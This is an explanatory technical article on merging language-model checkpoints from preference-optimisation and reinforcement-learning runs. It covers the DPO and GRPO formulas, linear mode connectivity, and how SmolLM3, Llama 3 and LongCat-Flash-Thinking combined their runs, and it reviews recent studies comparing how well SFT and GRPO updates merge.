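# Final model checkpoints made by averaging many preference-optimisation and reinforcement-learning runs

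## What it means to average training runs

Model merging computes the weights of one neural network from the weights of several others, without any further training. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does with an input, and a current language model has billions of them. The simplest merge takes the average of each weight across all the models. Some developers do this at the very end of training, after several runs from a common starting point, and release the result, which is a set of weights that none of the runs produced at any step.

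A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment, and the final checkpoint is the one a developer releases or deploys. A run is one execution of a training procedure, with its own data, settings and random seed (the number that determines random choices such as the order of the data). The checkpoints that go into a merge are called its ingredients.

Training usually proceeds in stages, each starting from the final checkpoint of the previous one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text) across an enormous corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score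 well.

Some models skip some of these stages. Hugging Face published the whole recipe for *SmolLM3* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model that had no reinforcement learning stage. Its developers pretrained it on about 11 trillion tokens, trained it further on long documents and worked reasoning, ran SFT on a dataset of 1.8 billion tokens, did a round of preference optimisation, and finished with a merge.

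### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

The older way to train on preferences has two steps. Developers fit a reward model, which learns from human or AI comparisons to give an answer a score, and then train the language model to score highly. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's, keeps it close to a fixed reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form: the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled. Solving that for the reward gives the log of a ratio of two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Their model of human preference (Bradley–Terry) uses only the difference between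 two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training makes as small as it can:

L = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ), averaged over all pairs.

Here x is a prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to answer y given x. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint, whose weights stay frozen. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

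With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693, because the model and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and σ(0) is 0.5. Training might then make the model 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer (a log ratio of 2) and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one (a log ratio of −3). The difference is 5, which multiplied by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the loss falls to 0.474. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change the weights most, because the gradient includes a factor that grows as the ranking gets worse.

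DPO has many variants. Hugging Face used one of them, anchored preference optimisation, for SmolLM3 and found it more effective in its own tests. This method controls whether the probability of each answer rises or falls, while DPO constrains only the gap between them. (The "anchor" in its name is unrelated to the anchor of a merge, discussed below.) IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared error around a target gap. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

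Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt the model samples a group of G answers, a reward model or a checking program gives them rewards r_1 to r_G, and each answer's advantage is its standing within the group:

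A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once, and a checker gives the correct answer 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If two of the four answers are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem provides no training signal.

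The full objective also clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each token, which limits how much one step can gain, and subtracts a KL penalty towards a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04. Among later recipes, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL penalty. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore presents GRPO and these two variants as treatments of a single quantity.

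The reference model matters for merging. DPO always uses one and GRPO often does, and it is commonly the checkpoint the run started from. These stages therefore tend to keep a model near its starting point, at least in its outputs.

### Anchor, update and merge

When several runs begin from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint is their anchor, written θ0. The update of a run is the difference it made, τ = θ − θ0, weight by weight. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this a task vector and works with it as an object in its own right, to add, subtract or scale. A linear merge of k runs is then

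θ_merged = θ0 + λ_1 τ_1 + λ_2 τ_2 + … + λ_k τ_k,

where each λ is a coefficient that the developer chooses.

For example, if a single weight is 0.50 in the anchor, 0.56 at the end of run A and 0.52 at the end of run B, the updates are 0.06 and 0.02. With both coefficients at one half, the merged weight is 0.54, the plain average of the two runs. With both at 1, it is 0.58, which is further from the anchor than either run's final value.

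Multiplying out the formula gives (1 − Σλ)·θ0 + Σ λ_i θ_i. If the coefficients add up to 1, the anchor θ0 drops out and the merge depends only on the checkpoints being merged. If they add up to less than 1, the merge lies between the weighted average of those checkpoints and the anchor. If they add up to more than 1, it lies past the average, further from the anchor. In both cases, the choice of anchor changes the result. For example, a DPO checkpoint's update is larger when measured from the pretrained model than from the SFT model it started from, because it then also includes the changes from SFT.

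Merging is easy to confuse with ensembling and distillation. An ensemble runs every model on the input and averages their outputs, so k models need k times the computation for each answer, while a merged model needs only as much as one. Distillation also produces a single model, but does so by training a student to match the outputs of one or more teachers. The teachers' weights are not averaged and need not have the same shape.

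A third related operation is folding an adapter into the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to W. Adding BA (times a fixed scale) to W afterwards gives an ordinary full-size checkpoint. Software often labels this step "merge", but it involves only one run, and the model computes exactly what it did before, apart from rounding. A developer can also average several LoRA runs, but needs to average the products BA rather than B and A separately. For example, if B = A = 1 in one run and B = A = −1 in another, both products are 1 and so is their average, but averaging B and A separately makes each of them 0, so their product is 0.

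### Three kinds of averaging

The oldest kind of averaging combines checkpoints from a single run. Ruppert proposed a running average of the points visited by a noisy optimiser in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky showed in 1992 that, for convex problems (those whose loss surface is a single bowl), this average converges as fast as any stochastic gradient method can. Neural networks have non-convex loss surfaces, and practitioners train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small random batches of data. They usually shrink the step size over time to reduce the noise.

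Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues revived the idea for image classifiers as stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They trained normally for about three quarters of the usual time, then kept the step size high so that the weights continued to move around the low-loss region. They saved a copy every epoch (one pass over the data) and averaged the copies equally. With the same training budget, this raised a 164-layer network's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark from 78.5% to 79.8%. The mechanism is clearer in a more extreme test, where the step size never fell. The individual checkpoints stayed at around 65%, but their average reached 81.7%. The researchers' explanation is that SGD circles the edge of a broad, flat region of low loss, and the average lands inside it. The averaged network often had a slightly worse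 training loss than the ordinary one but still did better on new images.

Developers can average the final checkpoints of several runs that have the same goal but differ in seed or settings. A developer who tries ten learning rates normally keeps the best model and discards the other nine. *Model soups* (2022) averaged such models and often got a better model than the best single run. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2018 paper, told the newsletter Interconnects that this works for the same reason as stochastic weight averaging, because the runs share a warm start and explore one local region. Wolfe's *Model Merging* traces the idea of averaging separately trained networks to the mid-1990s, before deep learning.

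A developer can average runs that have different goals. One run might train on mathematics, another on code and a third on refusing dangerous requests. The merged model is meant to have all three skills, rather than just a steadier version of what every run already does. Because each run has a skill the others lack, averaging can weaken that skill.

### Why the average can work

Averaging two good sets of weights could in principle produce a useless model, because a network's output is a highly non-linear function of its weights.

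Averaging the weights of models that lie close together approximates an ensemble, which averages their outputs, but requires running only one model. Izmailov and colleagues treat each model as the average plus a small deviation. To a first approximation, a model's output changes in proportion to its deviation. The deviations sum to zero by the definition of an average, so the first-order terms cancel, and the merged model differs from the ensemble only by terms of the order of the deviation squared. In their check on CIFAR-100, successive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.3% of labels, while the weight average and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

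For models further apart, the expansion is of little use, so researchers measure the loss directly at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of its two ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero (in practice, the paper allows up to 2 percentage points).

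They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same initial weights, varying only the data order and the random distortions of the images. For all but the smallest network, error in the middle of the line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. The rise disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for a small network (ResNet-20) or the first 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). Copies that split later also had less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on their smaller networks with a full-length schedule after the split, and got the same result.

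Runs that start from the same pretrained model share a very long period of early training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, while models trained from random weights do not. Wolfe reports that fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early language model, also tend to be connected if they come from the same pretrained weights.

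Independently trained networks are hard to average partly because their units may be in different orders. Suppose that one unit in a network responds to dates and its neighbour to names. If the two are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes the same function with its weights in a different order. Two networks trained from separate random initialisations generally don't end up with the same order, so a position-by-position average may mix the date unit of one with the name unit of the other. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, searched for reorderings and rotations that align two models without changing the function either computes. After alignment, the loss barrier between the models was close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small for models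 with billions. Runs from a common anchor start with the same arrangement, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disrupt it.

### How far the evidence reaches

Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can still have large loss barriers between them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many copies of BERT, a pretrained text model, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, yet some pairs had large barriers between them, and the models fell into two clusters, each connected within itself. Models in one cluster tended to predict that the second sentence followed whenever the two shared their words, whatever the order, so that "the dog scared the cat" would imply that the cat scared the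 dog. Models in the other cluster were more sensitive to syntax. Models well inside the word-matching cluster did not leave it with more training.

It is hard to say how much this matters for DPO and GRPO runs, because each BERT copy received a new output layer with random weights, which the seed also determined, and a preference-optimisation run adds no such layer. Juneja and colleagues also point out that low loss on the line between every pair of models does not ensure low loss in the middle of three or more, which applies to any merge of many runs. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) found that connectivity varies with the optimiser's settings, the architecture and the dataset, so a result for one recipe may not transfer to another.

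Direct evidence on preference optimisation and reinforcement learning is recent and limited. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates from several methods of training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. At a low learning rate, two SFT runs with different seeds produced nearly perpendicular updates (a cosine of 0.07, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction), yet the loss at the midpoint between the two models rose by only 0.004. Models with nearly perpendicular updates can therefore lie in the same basin, so the angle between updates is a poor test of whether a merge will work. The updates from DPO and from GRPO on the model's own answers were also nearly perpendicular to the SFT update, and roughly a tenth of its size. By the argument above about nearby models, small updates should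 favour merging, though the DPO update may be small partly because that run used a learning rate ten times lower and far less data.

The same paper reports a sharp barrier between DPO and RIFT, an SFT-like method that weights examples by reward, but its loss values don't support this well. Those printed for the second half of the line between the two models rise from 3.8 through 7.1 to 8.6, which is the loss of the DPO model itself, so none exceeds the loss at the worse end. The DPO model was also the most accurate of the set. The loss measures how readily a model gives the bare final answer straight after the question, which the paper concedes penalises DPO's longer solutions. The experiment covers only one subject and adapters on the attention layers, and it leaves open whether DPO and SFT-style checkpoints average well.

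*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights instead of computing gradients. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the two models' weights, and intermediate models often matched or beat both original models.

Connectivity is also a weaker assurance when the runs have different goals. Suppose a mathematics run scores 80% on a mathematics test and 60% on a code test, a code run scores the reverse, and both scores change evenly along the line between them. The mean error over the two tests is then 30% at every point, so the barrier is zero by the definition of Frankle and colleagues. Yet the average of the two runs scores 70% on each test, so it loses half of each run's lead over the other. A developer wants something closer to the property defined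 in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), which is that the merged model should behave on each task's inputs as if only that task's update were present. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains how this could happen, since the internal features of a model with two updates added are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one update each. But the formal property assumes that the tasks' inputs do not overlap. That is reasonable when one task uses pictures of birds and the other uses pictures of road signs, but much less so for a chat model, where a question about medication doses is relevant to both the helpfulness run and the safety run.

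## How published models were assembled

Developers were releasing merged models before most of this evidence existed. One example is Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open-weight models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models at each stage of post-training (reward modelling, SFT and DPO). These models came from experiments with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate).

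Meta went through these stages six times. In each round, the reward model picked the best of several sampled answers to a prompt, those answers became training examples for SFT, and DPO started from the SFT model. An average from an early round could influence the released model even if later rounds did not reuse its weights, because it generated or selected some of their training data. If every stage of every round ended in an average, Meta made 18 averages for each model, and the last one, over DPO models, produced the released weights. Meta did not publish how many models went into each average or what coefficients they had.

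### A soup and a long-context checkpoint

Hugging Face disclosed more about SmolLM3, including two coefficients. The order of the earlier training steps matters because the merge was used as a repair. After pretraining, the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to lengthen its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 64,000. They then trained it on 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning, followed by SFT and then anchored preference optimisation (APO).

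For the reasoning part of the APO data, the developers took preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. They used 169,000 pairs in all and a learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of the SFT rate, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The low learning rate should have kept the updates small, which favours merging.

APO improved the model at mathematics, coding, chat and several other things, but its scores on RULER, a benchmark of tasks over long inputs, had fallen. Hugging Face traced the loss back to the reasoning stage. APO was also unlikely to repair it, since its training data stopped at 24,000 tokens. The developers turned to merging instead of more training, and did it in two steps with MergeKit, an open-source merging library:

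θ_soup = w_1 θ_1 + w_2 θ_2 + … + w_n θ_n

θ_final = 0.9 θ_soup + 0.1 θ_LC

Here θ_1 to θ_n are the APO checkpoints, the w's are their averaging coefficients, which add up to 1, and θ_LC is a checkpoint with strong long-context performance. Hugging Face did not publish n or the w's. Four equally weighted APO checkpoints, for example, would each have a coefficient of 0.225 in the final model.

The second step looks different when measured from θ_B, the model at the end of the long-context training. All the reasoning training, SFT and APO came after that point, so θ_soup = θ_B + τ_soup, where τ_soup is the combined change from those stages. Suppose first that θ_LC is simply θ_B. Then

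θ_final = 0.9(θ_B + τ_soup) + 0.1 θ_B = θ_B + 0.9 τ_soup.

In that case the merge undoes a tenth of the weight changes made after long-context training and adds nothing new. A weight that went from 0.40 to 0.50 during that later training would end at 0.49. If θ_LC had further training of its own, with update τ_LC, the result is θ_B + 0.9 τ_soup + 0.1 τ_LC, so the merge also adds a tenth of that update.

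With this merge, Hugging Face recovered the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, twice the longest input in training. The model handles the extra length through YaRN, which rescales its position information. A coefficient of 0.1 was enough to bring back all of the lost score, which shows that a coefficient is a poor guide to how much an ingredient affects behaviour. Hugging Face reports that 0.9 and 0.1 worked best, but not how other ratios scored. It also says that the merged model keeps its performance across a wide range of tasks, but doesn't compare it with the soup alone, so it is hard to know how much, if at all, the merge lowered performance in mathematics or coding.

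### Which checkpoint was the second ingredient?

The announcement describes θ_LC only as "a mid-training checkpoint", which is ambiguous because Hugging Face uses "mid-training" for both the long-context stage and the reasoning stage. A checkpoint from the end of the reasoning stage would be a strange choice, because the model's long-context ability declined during that stage.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*, the repository of intermediate weights, has four post-training entries: mid-training, SFT, APO soup and "LC expert". The last is presumably a long-context expert. It is the most likely second ingredient of the merge because it has its own entry, but the repository's description does not identify the ingredients.

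The LC expert's training is also unclear. In *short sft config*, a discussion page for the model, the user zhengwenzhen described a "short SFT" phase between the long-context training and a branch named it-LC-expert, and asked what data and how many tokens the phase used. A member of the Hugging Face team replied that the SFT subsets without reasoning have a particular suffix in the published configuration. The user asked whether those subsets were the data for this phase, and the only further reply was a guess based on the announcement. The "it" in the branch name fits the user's account, since developers often use it to mean "instruction-tuned". But Hugging Face did not confirm the SFT phase in that exchange, and the amount of data remains unknown.

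Anyone with the released weights could test which checkpoint was mixed with the APO soup by computing 0.9 times the soup plus 0.1 times each candidate and comparing each result with the final model. If the published recipe is accurate, the right candidate should reproduce the final weights up to rounding error. This would show which of the two formulas above applies, but not what data the LC expert was trained on.

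The same test can't be used on the APO soup, because the checkpoints averaged to make it are not among the listed releases. Hugging Face lists 118 checkpoints from pretraining, about 94 billion tokens apart, and 10 from the long-context stage, but only a single entry for the APO soup.

This gap matters because the APO checkpoints may not come from separate runs. Hugging Face describes many APO runs, with learning rates from one ten-millionth to one hundred-thousandth, β from 0.01 to 0.99, and datasets of 2,000 to 340,000 pairs. A soup of those models would resemble Meta's averages over data versions and hyperparameters. But "each APO checkpoint" in the announcement could equally mean copies saved at different steps of one run, which would make the soup closer to stochastic weight averaging. SmolLM3 is therefore good evidence that developers release merged weights, but weaker evidence that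 they average many preference-optimisation runs.

A smaller inconsistency concerns the number of epochs in the reasoning stage. The announcement gives four epochs over 35 billion tokens, which matches the total of 140 billion, but Hugging Face later wrote of five. The figure of five may refer to trial runs, but someone rebuilding the θ's would need to know which number applies.

Shorter descriptions may omit the merge. In one version of the model card, for example, Hugging Face summarises post-training as mid-training, SFT and APO.

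### Separate reinforcement-learning runs

Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used merging for a different purpose in LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which it released in September 2025. The company wanted one model that was good at science and mathematics (STEM), at code and at agentic tasks, which involve using tools over several steps, so it trained a specialist for each and merged the three. The model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for each token.

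The Meituan LongCat Team found that reinforcement learning on a mixture of the domains was inefficient and gave worse results. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) attributes this to large shifts between training batches, because typical answers differ between domains. The team published the distribution of answer lengths in each domain, which supports the idea that the domains differ, but only scores from a mixed run would show how much the mixing hurt. Training on one domain after another avoided part of the problem, but made it hard to go back and improve an earlier skill.

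Hugging Face had a related problem when it tried GRPO on SmolLM3 after the release. The model can answer with or without extended reasoning, and each mode needed its own penalty on long answers. Hugging Face reported that training both modes together was unstable and that it had not found a solution.

Separate runs let Meituan choose settings for each domain. All three started from the same SFT checkpoint, which is the anchor of the later merge:

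- The STEM run allowed 64,000 tokens throughout and moved on to harder problems as training progressed. A reward model compared each answer with a reference answer.
- The code run began with a limit of 48,000 tokens, then raised it to 56,000 and 64,000 when the longest tenth of answers came close to the limit. The developers ran the programs to check them.
- The agentic run used mathematical problems that called for tools, with a fixed limit of 48,000 tokens. It gave an additional reward for tool calls in the correct format.

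The team trained the specialists with a modified GRPO. Among other changes, it removed the KL penalty, which it said would help the model make substantial updates. The penalty would also have kept the specialists close to the SFT model, so without it there was less reason to expect that they would be easy to average. Clipping remained, but it limits individual steps rather than the total distance from the SFT model.

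### Fusing the specialists

The team did not take a plain average. It regarded interference between the specialists as the main difficulty, meaning that a change one skill needs can cancel or distort a change another needs. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* describes three operations on the updates τ_i = θ_i − θ_SFT:

1. Normalise the size of the updates, so that a run that moved the weights a long way does not dominate the others.
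2. Drop some of the entries in each update, on the view that many of them are redundant. The team likens this to DARE, a merging method that sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.
3. Erase the entries that go against the majority. If most of the specialists raised a weight and one lowered it, the lowering is removed. This idea comes from another merging method, SCE.

For a single weight, one way to write the whole calculation is

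θ_fused = θ_SFT + λ(m_1 d_1 c_1 τ_1 + m_2 d_2 c_2 τ_2 + m_3 d_3 c_3 τ_3).

The number c_i rescales the update from run i. The factor d_i is 0 if dropout removes the entry. In DARE, d_i is slightly or much greater than 1 if the entry survives, depending on the dropout rate. The factor m_i is 0 if the majority rule erases the entry and 1 otherwise. λ is a coefficient shared by all runs.

Suppose the STEM, code and agentic runs changed a weight by +0.06, +0.01 and −0.01, and the STEM update as a whole is three times as large as each of the others. Normalising the updates turns these changes into +0.02, +0.01 and −0.01. With a dropout rate of one half, DARE doubles each change it keeps, so if it keeps all three they become +0.04, +0.02 and −0.02. The majority is positive, so the −0.02 is erased. The remaining changes add up to 0.06, compared with 0.04 if all three had been added.

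The size of the resulting change depends on λ. Adding the changes (λ = 1) moves the weight by 0.06, and averaging them over the three runs (λ = 1/3) moves it by 0.02. Meituan's description of the fusion doesn't specify λ, the dropout rate, whether normalisation applies to each layer or to the whole model, or how to determine the majority direction. If the changes were +0.01, +0.01 and −0.05, counting the runs would give a positive direction, but summing the changes would give a negative one. The description is enough to understand the method, but someone with all three specialists would still have to guess several settings to reproduce the fused model.

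### Training after the merge

LongCat-Flash-Thinking had one more stage. The team trained the fused model with PPO on a broad range of requests, such as creative writing and instruction following. The released weights are therefore the product of a training run that started from a merge, whereas SmolLM3's are the direct output of one. (A caption in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* can be read as putting the fusion last, but the detailed description of the training is clear that general reinforcement learning came after it.)

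This makes it harder to judge how well the merge worked. The team describes the fused model as nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning it would be hard to improve one skill without making another worse. Testing that claim would require comparing the fused model with each specialist and with models that combine the specialists in other ways. The main benchmark results, including 90.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 79.4% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, come from the model after the final stage. The whole recipe produced a strong model for its time, but these results don't measure how much the fusion contributed.

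One stated aim of the final stage was to keep abilities such as safety from regressing after the fusion. On Meituan's own safety tests, the released model scored 93.7% on harmful requests and 97.1% on criminal ones, the highest of the seven models compared. But these results don't include the SFT model or the fused model before PPO, so they don't show whether the fusion weakened the model's refusals and the final stage restored them, or whether the fusion did little damage.

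## Choosing which runs to average

A developer who plans to merge runs has several choices to make before training starts, because no merging method can change where a run began. The developer must choose the anchor, how the runs will differ, how long each will last, how many there will be and which checkpoints to keep.

### The anchor

The safest plan is to start every run from the same checkpoint, usually the SFT model, as Meituan did. Suppose run A starts from θ0 but run B starts from a newer SFT checkpoint, θ0′. Then θ_B = θ0′ + τ_B, where τ_B is the change made by run B, and run B's update relative to θ0 is τ_B + (θ0′ − θ0). The merge therefore includes part of the difference between the two SFT models as well as what run B learned. If the SFT models came from separate runs, that difference could easily be larger than τ_B, since SFT usually changes the weights more than DPO or GRPO does.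 The runs also need the same vocabulary, because each row of the embedding matrix must represent the same token in every model being averaged.

### What to vary

Averaging helps only if the runs make different errors. Changing just the seed gives some variety, and more in GRPO than in DPO, because in GRPO the seed also affects which answers the model samples and learns from. Changing the learning rate, β or the data mixture gives more variety. Training the runs on different domains gives the most, but each run's specialist skills are then harder to preserve in a merge.

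The training objective matters too. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning as ways to train models for merging. In their main experiments, which used Llama-3.1-8B and GRPO, they trained a specialist with each method on each of five tasks: mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles about who is lying (Knights and Knaves), and ranking search results. They merged the specialists in pairs and, for each task, averaged the score over all possible partners. The table shows their results for plain averaging and for TIES, a method that drops small changes and those that go against the majority direction.

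| Task | SFT alone | SFT, averaged | SFT, TIES | GRPO alone | GRPO, averaged | GRPO, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 37.8 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 53.1 |

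With TIES, the mean loss was 19% for SFT models and 7.1% for GRPO models. With plain averaging, it was 22% for SFT and 17% for GRPO. The SFT figures were calculated from a printed mean of 61.5 for the unmerged models, but the five scores average 65.1. The corrected SFT losses are 23% with TIES and 26% with plain averaging, so the error makes GRPO's advantage look smaller than it was.

The same pattern held for two other reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO and REINFORCE++) and two other base models. On mathematics, code and instruction following, TIES merges of SFT models lost 18% at 3 billion parameters, 13% at 8 billion and, going by the individual scores, 9% at 24 billion. Merges of GRPO models lost 5%, 2% and about zero at the same sizes. Larger models seem to merge better with either training method, though the three models come from two families.

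### The logic-puzzle result

Logic puzzles are the exception. Plain averaging lowered the GRPO specialist's score from 85.2 to 37.8, a 56% drop, and even TIES lowered it by 24%. Without this task, the mean GRPO drop would be only 4.8% with averaging and 1.9% with TIES.

Averaging probably hurt the puzzle score by halving the puzzle run's own update, rather than through interference from the partner's update. Ren and colleagues also tried task arithmetic, which in its usual form adds the same two updates, with a coefficient of 0.7 instead of the 0.5 of a plain average, and the puzzle score was 60.7. The larger coefficient also brings in more of the partner's update, so the score should have fallen if interference were the main problem. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which studied agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters, calls this weakening of an update "signal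 dilution".

The starting point may explain why performance on puzzles fell most. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following, but not on puzzles. Halving an update does less damage when the starting model can already do the task. The starting point also complicates the comparison with SFT, because the SFT specialists apparently started from the base model and had more to learn.

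Measuring a loss against the specialist's whole score can also understate how much merging loses. If an anchor scores 60 and a run raises it to 64, a merge that loses the entire gain still scores only 6% below the specialist. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, report the anchor's scores, so readers can calculate how much of the gain survived. They merged four specialists (mathematics, science, logic and code) built on reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The merged GRPO models kept 93% to 98% of the specialists' scores, compared with 65% to 67% for SFT. But the plain average of the GRPO runs kept only 66% of their gains over the anchor in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one. With TIES, the shares were 87% and 79%. The merged SFT models scored below the anchor.

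Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of logic puzzle and saw much smaller losses with TIES. The smaller model's score fell from 44.0 to 43.0, and the larger model's fell from 68.0 to 64.0. Their anchors already scored 31.0 and 62.0, so there was less improvement to lose.

### A contrary result

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, tested models published by various developers and reached the opposite conclusion. They averaged two 7-billion-parameter models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, and the result scored 63.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The two models scored 72.5% and 80.1% separately, and their common anchor scored 71.5%. Dilution can't explain a score this low, since shrinking an update to nothing would only return the model to 71.5%. In contrast, averaging two SFT models gave 71.9%, well above the 58.5% mean of their separate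 scores.

The SFT result is less impressive than it looks, because averaging did little more than return the MATH score to the anchor's level. One of the two models scored 45.5%, far below the anchor, and the other scored 71.5%. At 1.5 billion parameters, averaging two SFT models lowered the MATH score by 3.7 points relative to their mean. In the same evaluation, a code model scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which consists of much easier school problems. This suggests that the scoring program sometimes failed to find the answer, and merging could cause or remove such failures without changing the model's mathematical ability.

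In Wu's study, the reinforcement-learning merges lost accuracy on MATH in all six pairs. The results probably differ from those of the other two studies because Ren's and Zhu's teams each used one recipe to train the models they merged, while Wu's public models came from different data, settings and sometimes algorithms. Wu and colleagues note that it is hard to find SFT and reinforcement-learning models with the same base for a controlled comparison. A developer who controls all the runs is in a position closer to Ren's and Zhu's, and should be more cautious about adding somebody else's checkpoint.

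### Why GRPO runs might merge better

GRPO updates are much smaller than SFT updates. In Ren's mathematics runs, the norm of the update (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes) was 6.50 for SFT and 0.78 for GRPO. SFT changed 79.9% of the weights by more than 0.00001, and GRPO changed 25.0%. For code, SFT changed 78.0% and GRPO 20.7%, and for instruction following, SFT changed 73.9% and GRPO 24.1%.

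Ren and colleagues offer three explanations for the advantage of reinforcement learning in merging.

GRPO trains a model on answers it samples itself (on-policy data). These are already fairly probable, so learning them requires smaller changes than learning someone else's answers. To test this, the researchers tried rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on answers sampled from the original model. On mathematics its update had a norm of 2.36, so the source of the data does seem to matter. But they don't report merging these models, so the connection between on-policy data and better merges is untested. The learning rate was also five times higher for SFT than for GRPO. If rejection fine-tuning used the SFT rate, that difference alone could explain the remaining gap between 2.36 and GRPO's 0.78.

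As a model improves, more of its answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so the advantages shrink. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers correctly with probability p, the mean absolute GRPO advantage in a large group is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.2 at p = 0.99. The decline is slow, and the proof that advantages vanish assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. The SFT gradient also shrinks as the model becomes confident of the target tokens, though Ren and colleagues contrast the two by treating SFT updates as having a fixed intensity.

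They also measured a "conflict norm", which multiplies two updates entry by entry, keeps the negative products and takes their overall length. It grew more slowly for GRPO, but largely because GRPO updates are small. Halving both updates cuts the conflict norm to a quarter, even if they still disagree on exactly the same weights. The share of weights that two updates push in opposite directions doesn't depend on the size of the updates, and it was also lower for GRPO, particularly among the largest changes.

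**Negative examples.** GRPO gives bad answers negative advantages, which have no counterpart in SFT. In an ablation, the researchers set these advantages to zero, kept everything else the same, and merged checkpoints after equal numbers of steps. Models trained with the full method lost less performance when merged. They also scored higher before merging, averaging 73.4 over three tasks at convergence, compared with 68.8 for models trained without negative examples.

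Negative examples are the only factor that a merging experiment has isolated, and even their effect might come from the size of the updates or from their direction. The experiment lacks a control in which SFT is short enough, or its learning rate low enough, to produce updates as small as GRPO's. If merging those SFT runs worked as well as merging GRPO runs, a developer could get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

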